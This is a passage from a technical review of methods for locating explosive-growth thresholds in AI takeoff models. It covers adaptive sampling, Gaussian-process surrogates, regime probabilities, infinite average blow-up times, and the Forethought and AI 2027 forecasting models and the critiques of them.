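at every point x on the predicted boundary, where δ is the largest acceptable error. In the example model η rises by 1.01 for each unit of r, so the four-run Gaussian process, with a standard deviation of 0.003 at the crossing, already locates the threshold to within 0.006.

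The choice of δ depends on how well the parameters are known. If r follows a normal distribution with the mean and standard error of Epoch AI's chess estimate, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the probability that r exceeds it by 1.4 percentage points. Locating the boundary more precisely than this would be of little use, and pointless with a ten-year horizon, which by itself shifts the boundary by 0.054.

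This rule relies on the surrogate's standard deviations, which depend on the length-scale. Chen and Fuge keep the length-scale fixed during the search because re-estimating it after every run would push it towards zero. Runs near the boundary would make the function look steeper and so shorten the estimated length-scale, which would place the next run even closer to the boundary.

Their rule for finishing a piece of the boundary uses the same score as straddle, b s(x) − |μ(x)|. The program runs a candidate only if its score is at least m. Since μ is 0 on the estimated boundary, the program moves on when s is below m/b everywhere on the piece. With their main settings, m = 0.3 and b = 0.39, this limit is 0.77, where s is 1 far from all runs. For any point the program treats as explored, there is at most a 35% chance that the hidden function is on the wrong side by more than 0.3. That is a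 weak guarantee for a single point, although the overall F1 score was 0.90.

With margin sampling, the estimated boundary can stop moving even when it misses a bend, so stopping for that reason alone is risky. A safer rule also requires a minimum number of consecutive exploratory runs without a surprise. When only labels are available, there is no η from which to compute a standard deviation, so the researcher can apply that requirement and also check what share of a fixed set of points changed predicted label in the last few rounds.

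### Accuracy and the number of parameters

*The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) works out how many noise-free runs any method needs to approximate a level set. The approximation must contain the whole level set and no point where the output differs from the threshold by more than a tolerance Δ.

Their method, Bisect and Approximate, extends bisection to several parameters. It divides every parameter's range in half, which gives 2ᵈ boxes for d parameters, and runs the model in each box. The researcher must supply a limit on how fast the output can change, which the program uses to discard boxes where the output can't reach the threshold. It then divides the remaining boxes again.

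For η = λ − β, with λ and β each between 0.5 and 1.5 and one run at the centre of each square, six rounds take 1,124 runs and produce squares 1/64 of the range wide. A full grid of squares that size would take 4,096 runs. Each further round halves the width of the squares and needs roughly twice as many new runs as the round before, because the method only adds runs along the boundary line. The full grid covers the whole area, so it needs four times as many runs for each halving.

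For functions in general, the number of runs grows in proportion to

(1/Δ)^(d/p)

The smoothness p is 1 if the output has a limited slope but may have kinks, and 2 if the slope also changes at a limited rate. Bachoc and colleagues prove that no deterministic method has a better rate in the worst case, and an ordinary grid achieves the same rate. The proof uses an output that equals the threshold everywhere except on one small bump. A method can find the bump only by running the model there, so it has to search the whole space.

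Growth models are rarely that difficult. For well-behaved smooth functions, including convex ones, d − 1 replaces d in the exponent. The table shows how many times more runs each extra decimal place of accuracy takes.

| Parameters | Limited slope, worst case | Smooth, worst case | Smooth and well behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | A few extra runs |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
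| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 320 |

Adaptive sampling removes one dimension from the problem. For smooth outputs, this cuts the number of runs by a factor of 3.2 for each decimal place of accuracy, whether the model has two parameters or six. The constants in front of these rates also grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so an adaptive design with six parameters still needs many runs.

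The choice of output can matter more than the choice of sampling method. For example, if the output is λ − β, Bisect and Approximate can reproduce it exactly from four runs by interpolating between the corners of a box.

### Screening out weak parameters

Reducing six parameters to three lowers the factor in the last column from 320 to 10. In a simple screening method, the researcher picks a few starting points, changes one parameter at a time from each and records the change in η. This takes 35 runs with six parameters and five starting points. The researcher then fixes any parameter whose effect is small compared with the required precision.

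A parameter can matter in only part of the space, so one starting point isn't enough. In Whitfill and Wu's model with a fixed amount of compute, the weight on compute moves the threshold when σ is exactly 1 but not when σ is above 1.

The result also depends on the labelling rule. The initial growth rate g doesn't affect whether the example model has a singularity, so a study of that question can leave g out. If the question is whether the model diverges within ten years, the boundary is at ε = 1/(120g), so g has a large effect.

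Small samples can make irrelevant parameters look important. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) tested this with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which trims the parameter space to a box containing mostly the cases of interest. On 19 test functions with some irrelevant inputs, PRIM's boxes after 400 runs limited on average 2.8 more inputs than mattered. The excess fell to 0.1 when a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, learned from the same 400 runs and then labelled 100,000 new points for PRIM. So it is worth making a few runs near the final boundary with each fixed parameter at its lowest and highest values.

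### Checking the result

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random runs | Overall error rate, large missed regions | Small errors in the boundary's position |
| Pairs of runs on both sides of the boundary | Local errors in position | Separate regions |
| Longer horizon and smaller time steps | Wrong labels from the simulation itself | Errors in the sampling |
| Second search from another initial sample | Dependence on a lucky or unlucky start | Errors that both searches share |
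| A case with a known threshold | Mistakes anywhere in the program | Parts of the model that the known case switches off |

Testing the surrogate requires fresh runs that were not used to fit it. If it correctly predicts all of 100 such runs, chosen at random, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on less than 3% of the space. Few random runs land close to the boundary, so this test gives little information about the boundary's exact position.

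To test the boundary's position directly, the researcher picks random points on the estimated boundary and makes a pair of runs for each, one on each side at a perpendicular distance δ. If 20 pairs all have the predicted labels, no more than 14% of the boundary is off by more than δ, again with 95% confidence. These runs need a long horizon. For δ = 0.02 on the line λ = β, the explosive run of each pair has ε = 0.028 and takes 230 months to diverge.

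How far the boundary moves when the horizon H doubles shows how much error remains. In the example model, the estimated threshold is 1.054 with a ten-year horizon and 1.027 with a twenty-year horizon. The error is proportional to 1/H, so the true value is 2 × 1.027 − 1.054 = 1.000. If the boundary doesn't move, the first horizon was long enough, or the runs diverge too slowly to detect with either horizon.

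Arzamasov measures agreement between two searches as the volume where their boxes overlap, divided by the volume that at least one box covers. Averaged over all his test systems, agreement was only 43% for PRIM with 400 runs and 53% with the random forest. He notes that high agreement does not prove a result is right, since a method that always returned the whole parameter space would score 100%.

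The network model of software and hardware research is a convenient test case because its threshold is known. With no automation of hardware research and r = 1.386 for software, the threshold is at 72% automation. If the program returns 72%, the solver, the labels and the sampler all work in that case. A threshold noticeably above 72% suggests that the horizon is too short.

### Adaptive sampling in scenario studies

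Policy analysts face a similar problem when they look for the conditions under which a plan fails, a search they call scenario discovery. They usually start with model runs chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. According to Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018), researchers have developed many ways to analyse such runs but have paid too little attention to how to choose them.

In *Scenario generation using adaptive sampling*, Islam and Pruyt (2016) used adaptive sampling to look for every kind of behaviour that a model of resource scarcity can produce. They chose new runs based on the outputs so far, using the roughness of each simulated path to measure its complexity. In a related conference paper on mineral and metal scarcity, *Adaptive sampling to explore the behavioral spectrum of system dynamics models*, this approach found more kinds of behaviour than random sampling did. For a growth model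 with unknown regimes, such a search would be a useful first step before trying to locate a boundary between them.

Torres Lahoz and colleagues looked for the boundary between conditions in which extra vegetation along a Copenhagen street would reduce the stress of people walking there and conditions in which it would not. The uncertain parameters were the shares of buildings and people in view and how extraverted the walker is. After 100 spread-out runs, a Gaussian process predicted the outcome at many more points, PRIM drew a box around the predicted failures, and the program chose the next run from inside the box or on its border. It repeated these steps for 50 runs.

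Torres Lahoz and colleagues tested the result on 200 spread-out runs, and 192 of the predicted labels were right. A version that sampled only from the border of the box got 188 right. These scores are less impressive than they look, because only 19 of the 200 runs were failures, so predicting that the policy never fails would have been right 181 times. They also didn't compare the method with 150 spread-out runs, so we can't tell how much the adaptive choice contributed. They call it a proof of concept and want tests on other simulators. Their model was fast enough for them to do 300 runs per setting without adaptive sampling.

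That comparison matters because much of the saving in an adaptive study could come from the surrogate. In Arzamasov's experiments, where all the runs were spread out in advance, fitting a random forest to 400 runs gave PRIM boxes about as good as those from 1,600 runs without the forest.

PRIM's boxes suit some growth models better than others. The explosive regime in Tadepalli's model, where both returns ratios exceed 1, is a box. The region where λ exceeds β is not a box in λ and β, but it becomes one if the researcher uses λ/β as a parameter.

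The takeoff papers by Li and colleagues, Tadepalli, Davidson and colleagues, and Whitfill and Wu derive their thresholds by algebra, so none needed an adaptive search. A model that combined several research sectors, compute bottlenecks, deployment delays and a ceiling on software would probably have no formula for its thresholds. If each run of that model took minutes, the run time would be well above the break-even time for a single processor.

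## Estimating regime probabilities and reporting outputs that diverge

An adaptive search produces a boundary and a list of labelled runs. The share of those runs that are explosive depends on where the program placed them, and it deliberately places them near the boundary, so the share does not estimate the probability of an explosion. In the example model, four of the eight bisection runs that located the threshold were explosive, a share of 50%. The program would have made the same eight runs if the researcher had considered an explosion almost certain or almost impossible.

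An even grid has a milder form of the same problem. On the range from 0.727 to 2.094, 80% of its runs explode because 80% of the range lies above 1. That share equals the probability of an explosion only if all values in the range are equally plausible and values outside it are impossible.

The missing ingredient is the prior. The illustrative prior that Li and colleagues use for r is log-normal, which means that ln r has a normal distribution. It puts 5% of its weight below 0.727 and 5% above 2.094, to match an interval that the Chan paper quotes. These two values give ln r a mean of 0.210 and a standard deviation of 0.322, so the median of r is 1.23 and

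P(r > 1) = Φ(0.210/0.322) = 0.743

This calculation needs only the prior and the position of the boundary.

### Applying the boundary to draws from the prior

When there are several parameters and the boundary is a curve, the researcher can do the same calculation by drawing many parameter combinations from the prior, using the surrogate or classifier to predict the regime of each one, and calculating the share predicted to be explosive. This requires no new model runs. With 10,000 draws, the random error in the share has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and with a million draws it is negligible.

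The remaining error comes from the boundary. The prior density of r at the threshold is almost exactly 1, so moving the boundary by 0.01 changes the probability by about 0.01. The last bracket in the bisection search ran from 0.999 to 1.005, which puts the probability between 0.739 and 0.744. Using a ten-year horizon causes a larger error, lowering the probability to 0.69.

A Gaussian process also says how sure it is of each prediction. Instead of counting a draw as simply explosive or not, the researcher can add up the probabilities that the elasticity η is positive:

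P(explosive) ≈ average of Φ(μ(x)/s(x)) over the draws x

This gives a better central estimate but doesn't show how far off it could be, because errors at neighbouring points are correlated. The researcher can estimate that uncertainty by drawing a few hundred complete surfaces from the Gaussian process, calculating the explosive share for each, and reporting the range.

Predictions can fail outside the range the runs covered, and a tenth of this prior's probability lies outside 0.727 to 2.094. Two extra runs, at r = 0.5 and r = 3, would be enough to check the labels there, because raising r never turns an explosive run into a non-explosive one.

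A small set of runs drawn directly from the prior gives an independent check on the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate predicts a 74% probability of explosive growth, and its only errors in 100 such runs are two explosive runs that it labels non-explosive. Adding those two percentage points raises the estimate to 76%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Using the 100 labels alone would give a standard error of about 4.4 points.

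### Weighting the runs

The second correction uses the labels themselves and doesn't need a fitted boundary. Each run gets a weight

w(x) = prior density at x / sampling density at x

where the sampling density describes how likely the program was to choose that point. The probability of an explosion is then the total weight of the explosive runs divided by the total weight of all runs.

Suppose a program runs the example model 100 times. It draws 80 values of r at random between 0.9 and 1.1, 10 from the part of the prior below that band, and 10 from the part above it. Half of the runs explode.

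| Range of r | Runs | Label | Average weight per run | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 10 | Not explosive | 1.63 | 16.3% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 40 | Not explosive | 0.23 | 9.3% |
| 1 to 1.1 | 40 | Explosive | 0.26 | 10.4% |
| Above 1.1 | 10 | Explosive | 6.39 | 63.9% |

The explosive runs hold 74.3% of the weight, which is the correct probability of explosive growth. But one run above 1.1 counts as much as 25 runs just above the threshold. Because the weights are so unequal, these 100 runs estimate the average of an output that varies across the whole range only about as precisely as 23 independent draws from the prior would.

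Weighting fails if the program had no chance of sampling a region to which the prior gives positive probability, because weights cannot make up for missing runs. It also fails for bisection, straddle and other rules that always pick the highest-scoring candidate. These rules choose each point with certainty, so there is no sampling density to divide by. Using weights therefore requires a design that is random from the start, for example one that draws each new run from a mixture of the prior and a band around the estimated boundary. The band can move between rounds as long as the program records the density it used for each run.

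Applying the fitted boundary usually gives more precise regime probabilities than weighting. Weighting is safer when the researcher doesn't trust the surrogate, and it also works for quantiles and averages of other outputs.

### Labels from random runs

If the model is random, short runs can be mislabeled, which distorts the estimated probability even when the placement of the runs does not. Li and colleagues calculate how long a run must be in their model of randomly timed improvements. Suppose an observer knows the initial rate of improvements and has to distinguish steady exponential growth, r = 1, from the example model's r of 1.386, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement raises software by 10%, the observer needs to see 30 improvements, which takes 11.4 months on average in the accelerating case.

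The required number rises as r gets closer to 1. Halving the growth exponent ε raises it by a factor of about 1.6, and no fixed number is enough for every r above 1.

If 5% of labels were wrong in each direction, the expected share of explosive labels under the prior would be

0.743 × 0.95 + 0.257 × 0.05 = 0.719

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.90. This is only a first approximation, because real error rates are higher near the threshold than far from it.

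### How the question changes the probability

| Question | Boundary in r | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of software progress in the first 12 months? | 1.50 | 27% |
| Divergence within five years? | 1.107 | 63% |
| Divergence within ten years? | 1.054 | 69% |
| Divergence at any time? | 1 | 74% |
| Three years of software progress in the first 12 months, after an eightfold initial speed-up? | 0.69 | 96% |

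All five probabilities use the same prior, so "the probability of an explosion" means little until the writer states the labelling rule.

The choice of prior matters as much. If r instead followed a normal distribution with the mean and standard error of Epoch AI's chess estimate, the probability that it exceeds 1 would be 13%. The probability also depends on how the parameters vary together. If λ and β were independent, each with the spread that the prior gives r, and their median ratio were unchanged, the ratio would be more uncertain and the probability would fall from 74% to 68%.

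### Why the average waiting time is infinite

The average blow-up time can't be used to estimate when the explosion happens, because it is infinite. Runs with r at or below 1 never blow up, so the average over the whole prior is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that the average is still infinite among the runs that are certain to explode.

Their argument is short when growth is smooth. The blow-up time is T* = 1/(εg), so it exceeds t exactly when

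0 < ε < 1/(gt)

For large t this is a thin strip next to the threshold, and the prior density π of ε hardly changes across it. The probability of landing in the strip is therefore about π(0)/(gt), its height times its width. Dividing by the probability that ε is positive gives

P(T* > t | ε > 0) ≈ π(0) / (g P(ε > 0) t)

With the example prior, π(0) is 0.992, g is 0.154 a month and P(ε > 0) is 0.743, so the chance of waiting longer than t months is about 8.67/t. This approximation gives 7.2% at ten years and 14.4% at five years, compared with exact values of 7.4% and 15.0%.

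The average waiting time is the area under the curve that gives the probability of still waiting at each date. The area under 8.67/t grows as 8.67 ln t, without limit, so each tenfold extension of the time span adds 20 months to the average. Capping every waiting time at ten years gives an average of 31 months among explosive runs. The average rises to 51 months with a cap of a hundred years and 71 months with a cap of a thousand.

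A computer simulation would hide the problem because any finite sample has a finite average. In a sample of 1,000 explosive draws, the longest wait has about an even chance of exceeding 1,000 years, in which case that draw alone would add at least a year to the average. A second sample of the same size could give a very different average, and a larger sample would usually give a higher one.

The median doesn't have this problem. Among runs that explode, the median wait is 17.3 months, close to the 16.7 months that the central estimates of λ and β give. The long waits all come from runs with r just above 1.

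The proof requires only that the prior density is continuous and positive at the threshold, which is true of most priors that leave the regime in doubt. It also covers equal-sized improvements that arrive at random, with the same constant whatever their size. A prior that excludes values near the threshold gives a finite average wait, but the researcher's choice of cutoff then determines the longest possible wait. For example, if r had to be above 1.05, no wait could exceed 129 months.

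### Randomness in the arrival of ideas

The random timing of improvements spreads out the explosion date too, but it doesn't produce the long tail. If r is known to be 1.386 and each improvement doubles software, the chance of waiting longer than t months is, for large t, about

90 e^(−t/4.5)

This probability is only about 0.014% after five years, compared with 15.0% when the uncertainty is about r. After ten years it is a few in ten billion. In this setting, a very slow first improvement is almost enough to make the explosion unusually late, because each later improvement arrives faster on average.

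The size of the improvements strongly affects the spread. The following figures from Li and colleagues all use the example's exponents and the same initial growth rate.

| Each improvement raises software by | Mean (months) | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14.0% |
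| 900% (a tenfold jump) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 19.6% |

Larger improvements make both early and late dates more likely, even though the mean moves later. Nobody has measured the size of "one improvement", so modellers have to assume a value. The rows are also based on improvements of equal size. Li and colleagues prove that equal sizes give the smallest relative spread for a given mean, so improvements of varying size would make the date even less predictable.

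The relative uncertainty in forecasts of the remaining time stays the same as the explosion approaches. With known parameters and doubling-sized improvements, the expected time left is always 4.22 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times it. A government that needs 12 months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The example model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would have to start preparing before the simulation begins.

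### Summaries that stay finite

A survival curve shows, for each date, the share of draws that have not yet exploded. Draws that never explode stay in the count, so infinite values need no special treatment. Under the example prior, 25% of all draws explode within one year, 47% within two, 63% within five and 69% within ten. About 26% never explode, and the remaining 5% or so, which have r slightly above 1, explode after more than ten years.

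The simulation alone can't separate those last two groups. A curve that looks flat at ten years is still falling slowly, so its final value overstates the "never" share. The researcher gets that share from the fitted boundary or from algebra, and can draw it as a horizontal line that the curve falls towards.

Runs interrupted before they explode or reach the end of the simulated period can bias the estimated chance of an explosion. Suppose that, of ten draws from the prior, four explode at months 6, 11, 15 and 28, two stop at month 24 when computing time runs out, and four reach month 120 without exploding. Dropping the two interrupted runs gives a 4/8 or 50% chance of an explosion by month 28, and counting them as non-explosive gives 40%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use for patients who leave a study, counts each run for as long as it lasted. After month 15, 70%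 of the runs have not exploded. Five runs are still running just before month 28 and one of them then explodes, so the estimated share that has not exploded falls to 0.7 × 4/5 = 56%, and the estimated chance of an explosion by month 28 is 44%.

The method assumes that the reason a run stops is unrelated to when it would have blown up. A horizon proportional to 1/g helps place the boundary correctly, but it breaks this assumption because g also affects the blow-up date. For a survival curve, using the same horizon in months for every run is safer.

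Quantiles can be read directly from the curve. An infinite quantile is still informative, but an infinite average no longer reflects any of the finite values.

| Summary under the example prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model ever diverges | 74% |
| Median blow-up time, if it diverges | 17.3 months |
| 5th and 95th percentiles, if it diverges | 5.4 and 176 months |
| Median blow-up time over all draws | 27.5 months |
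| Upper quartile over all draws | Never |
| Thousandfold better software: median and 90% range | 22 months (5.9 to 135) |
| Three years of software progress at the old pace: median and 90% range | 20 months (5.9 to 85) |

The two medians for the blow-up time differ by ten months because one excludes the draws that never diverge. Reporting that median, 17.3 months, without saying it is conditional on divergence makes the model look faster than it is.

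The last two rows apply to every draw, explosive or not, since all of them eventually reach these milestones. They also depend less on how the model behaves at implausibly high levels of software. For a reader who wants to know how soon things could change, the time taken to complete a set amount of progress is probably the most useful number in the table. Three years of software progress means a 256-fold improvement here, and the median draw achieves this in 20 months instead of 36.

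### What a cap does to the results

Many programs replace infinite values with a large number so that they can compute averages. The average then mostly reflects that number. If every run that has not diverged by month 120 gets a blow-up time of 120 months, the average over the whole prior is 54 months. Doubling the cap to 240 months raises the average to 89 months without any change to the model.

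Capping the level of software is worse because the average then depends on the cap. Under the example prior, nearly half of the draws have diverged by month 24. Raising the cap from a million to a trillion times the starting level raises the average at that date from about 480,000 to about 470 billion times the starting level. The median is about 6,200 times the starting level with either cap.

A cap is harmless if the researcher uses it only to rank runs, because it does not change a median or quantile that lies below it. It is also harmless in the survival curve, where reaching the horizon only ends the observation. If an average has to include capped values, the report should state the cap and show the result for a second cap at least ten times as large.

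### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought study of how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be puts a ceiling on software, so every draw is finite. The simulation also advances one doubling of software at a time and calculates how long each doubling takes, so it can't step past a singularity. It begins when AI systems take over all the research at an AI company, with the equivalent of 30 copies of each human researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast.

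Four parameters vary between draws.

| Parameter | Range | Median | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Log-uniform |
| Returns ratio at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the software ceiling | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 | Uniform |
| Effect of parallel labour on the pace of progress | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |

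The draws come straight from the prior, so here the share that pass a test is a probability. In 57% of them, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years do. Within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

Three years of AI progress in one year requires software progress at six times its old pace. In 60% of the draws, the initial speed-up is at least six, so these draws would pass the test by keeping that pace, without further acceleration from the feedback loop.

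| Test | Pace required | Draws that start at that pace | Draws that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of progress in one year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| Ten years in one year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| Three years in four months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| Ten years in four months | 60 times | None | 12% |

Some draws that start slowly speed up enough to pass, and some that start fast slow down and fail. But the best-known result, the roughly 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, depends more on the assumed initial jump than on the returns ratio. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month tests. With the median parameters, each early doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, compared with 24% less in the example model, and the returns ratio falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

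About 58% of the draws start with a returns ratio above 1 and so accelerate at first. This is close to the 57% above only by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things.

Davidson and Houlden drew the returns ratio independently, although one could argue for drawing its two parts, the parallel-labour parameter and β, and dividing the first by the second. They drew the ratio because the evidence is about how fast outputs have grown relative to inputs, which constrains the ratio more tightly than either part. For a given ratio, a draw with a strong effect of parallel labour then implies a high β. This seems the better choice for estimating a regime probability, since the boundary depends only on the ratio.

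Two variants test the model's structure. In the first, the developer uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the results. In the second, automation arrives gradually over five years, and the simulation starts with a higher returns ratio and a ceiling further away. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden flag the ceiling as the most uncertain input. It is based on a comparison with the efficiency of human learning and on guesses about how far AI could go beyond that.

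### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

A well-known forecast from 2025 shows what happens when modellers put a formula with a singularity into a simulation without paying much attention to where the singularity comes from. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the models behind it predicts when AI will match the best programmers at an AI company while working much faster and at lower cost. It extrapolates the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, here 80%.

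The forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This is the example model's equation for a different quantity, with ε = 0.152 instead of 0.39. The doubling times add up to

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

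after which the time horizon is infinite.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the 45 months do not depend on the starting time horizon or the level that counts as superhuman. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number as the time horizon because it raises a negative number to a fractional power. The example model's formula does the same for any date after T*, so a program should compare the date with T* before evaluating the formula.

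Starting the curve at 15 nanoseconds shows how odd this is. It reaches 15 minutes after 36 doublings, which take 44 months, and becomes infinite one month later. When a Reddit user made this change in the published simulation, the forecast still peaked in 2026, with a median of 2035.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. It argues that a lower time horizon should come with a longer doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems are, not on the date. In terms of the example model, titotal lowered the starting level while holding the initial growth rate g fixed, whereas the response's argument amounts to holding the constant c fixed. With c fixed, a curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds has a first doubling time of 16 years and takes 163 years to diverge.

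The authors' reading makes more sense for a power law. It also means that a user who changes one input of the program has to change another by hand, which is easy to overlook.

titotal's second objection is harder to answer. The original model fixed the 10% reduction with no uncertainty, although the singularity date is inversely proportional to it. A reduction of 5% would give 90 months and one of 15% would give 30. If the reduction had a prior with positive density at zero, the average date would be infinite, by the argument above.

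titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three free parameters. One was the superexponential curve and the other was a faster-than-exponential curve of a different form. They fit almost equally well, but in 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a few months. The authors agree that many curves fit the data, and defend theirs with a conceptual argument. An AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, because the measure compares it with humans. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the curve has to reach infinity at some point.

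On this view the infinity is a property of the measuring scale, just as the average time between mistakes becomes infinite for a system that stops making them. titotal doubts that time horizons should go to infinity, and thinks that a human with unlimited time could accomplish a great deal. Much of this disagreement is about whether a task's length means how long humans need or how difficult it is. Even if the argument is right, it shows that this measure has a singularity somewhere but doesn't give its date.

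The forecasters also set the probability of the singular regime directly, by choosing the weight on the superexponential curve, so the share of simulated runs with a singularity reflects what they believed beforehand. In the example prior, by contrast, the 74% follows from uncertainty about r and a boundary that the model determines.

Running the model backwards exposed an error in the program. The code set the research speed multiplier from AI assistance at 1.1 now and 8.5 once the target is reached, and interpolated between these values on a log scale. Extending this back to 2022 gives a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI assistance slowed research down. The code was meant to interpolate the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 instead of 3.06 halfway to the target. Fixing the error moved the median forecast by about nine months, and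 the AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for the corrections.

Together, the fixes, including those a second critic prompted, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 under one forecaster's parameters. The probability of reaching the target by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, so someone who saw only the median would wrongly conclude that 2027 had dropped out of the forecast.

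titotal's broader complaint was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. The authors replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both sides recommend plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

### The blow-up date as the limit of a model

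The hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population has the form

N(t) ∝ 1/(t* − t)

where t* is 13 November 2026. This is the example model's equation with ε = 1, so the population doubles every time the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 66 years left, and the next doubling was due by 1993. World population was about 3 billion in 1960 and did not reach 6 billion until 1999. When Li and colleagues were writing in October 2026, with the date a month away, the population was still finite. By then the hyperbola required it to double within about two weeks.

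The curve failed because growth stopped depending on population size in the way the equation assumed. Such models normally fail this way, long before they reach infinity. The Chan paper therefore treats infinite progress in finite time as the point where its model breaks down, not as a prediction.

We can estimate when the equation starts to describe something that can't happen. Suppose software can't double in less than a week, because training and testing a new system take time. The example model crosses this limit at month 15.7, about a month before T*, when software is roughly 1,500 times better than at the start. The date to report is month 15.7, together with the limit that produced it.

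For an explosion close to the threshold, the assumption that software can grow without limit fails first. At r = 1.05, software would pass 10^16 times its starting level, the highest ceiling Forethought considers, at month 109. That is 20 months before the predicted explosion, and the doubling time is still well above a week. The very long waits that make the average infinite therefore come from runs that a ceiling would stop before they diverged.
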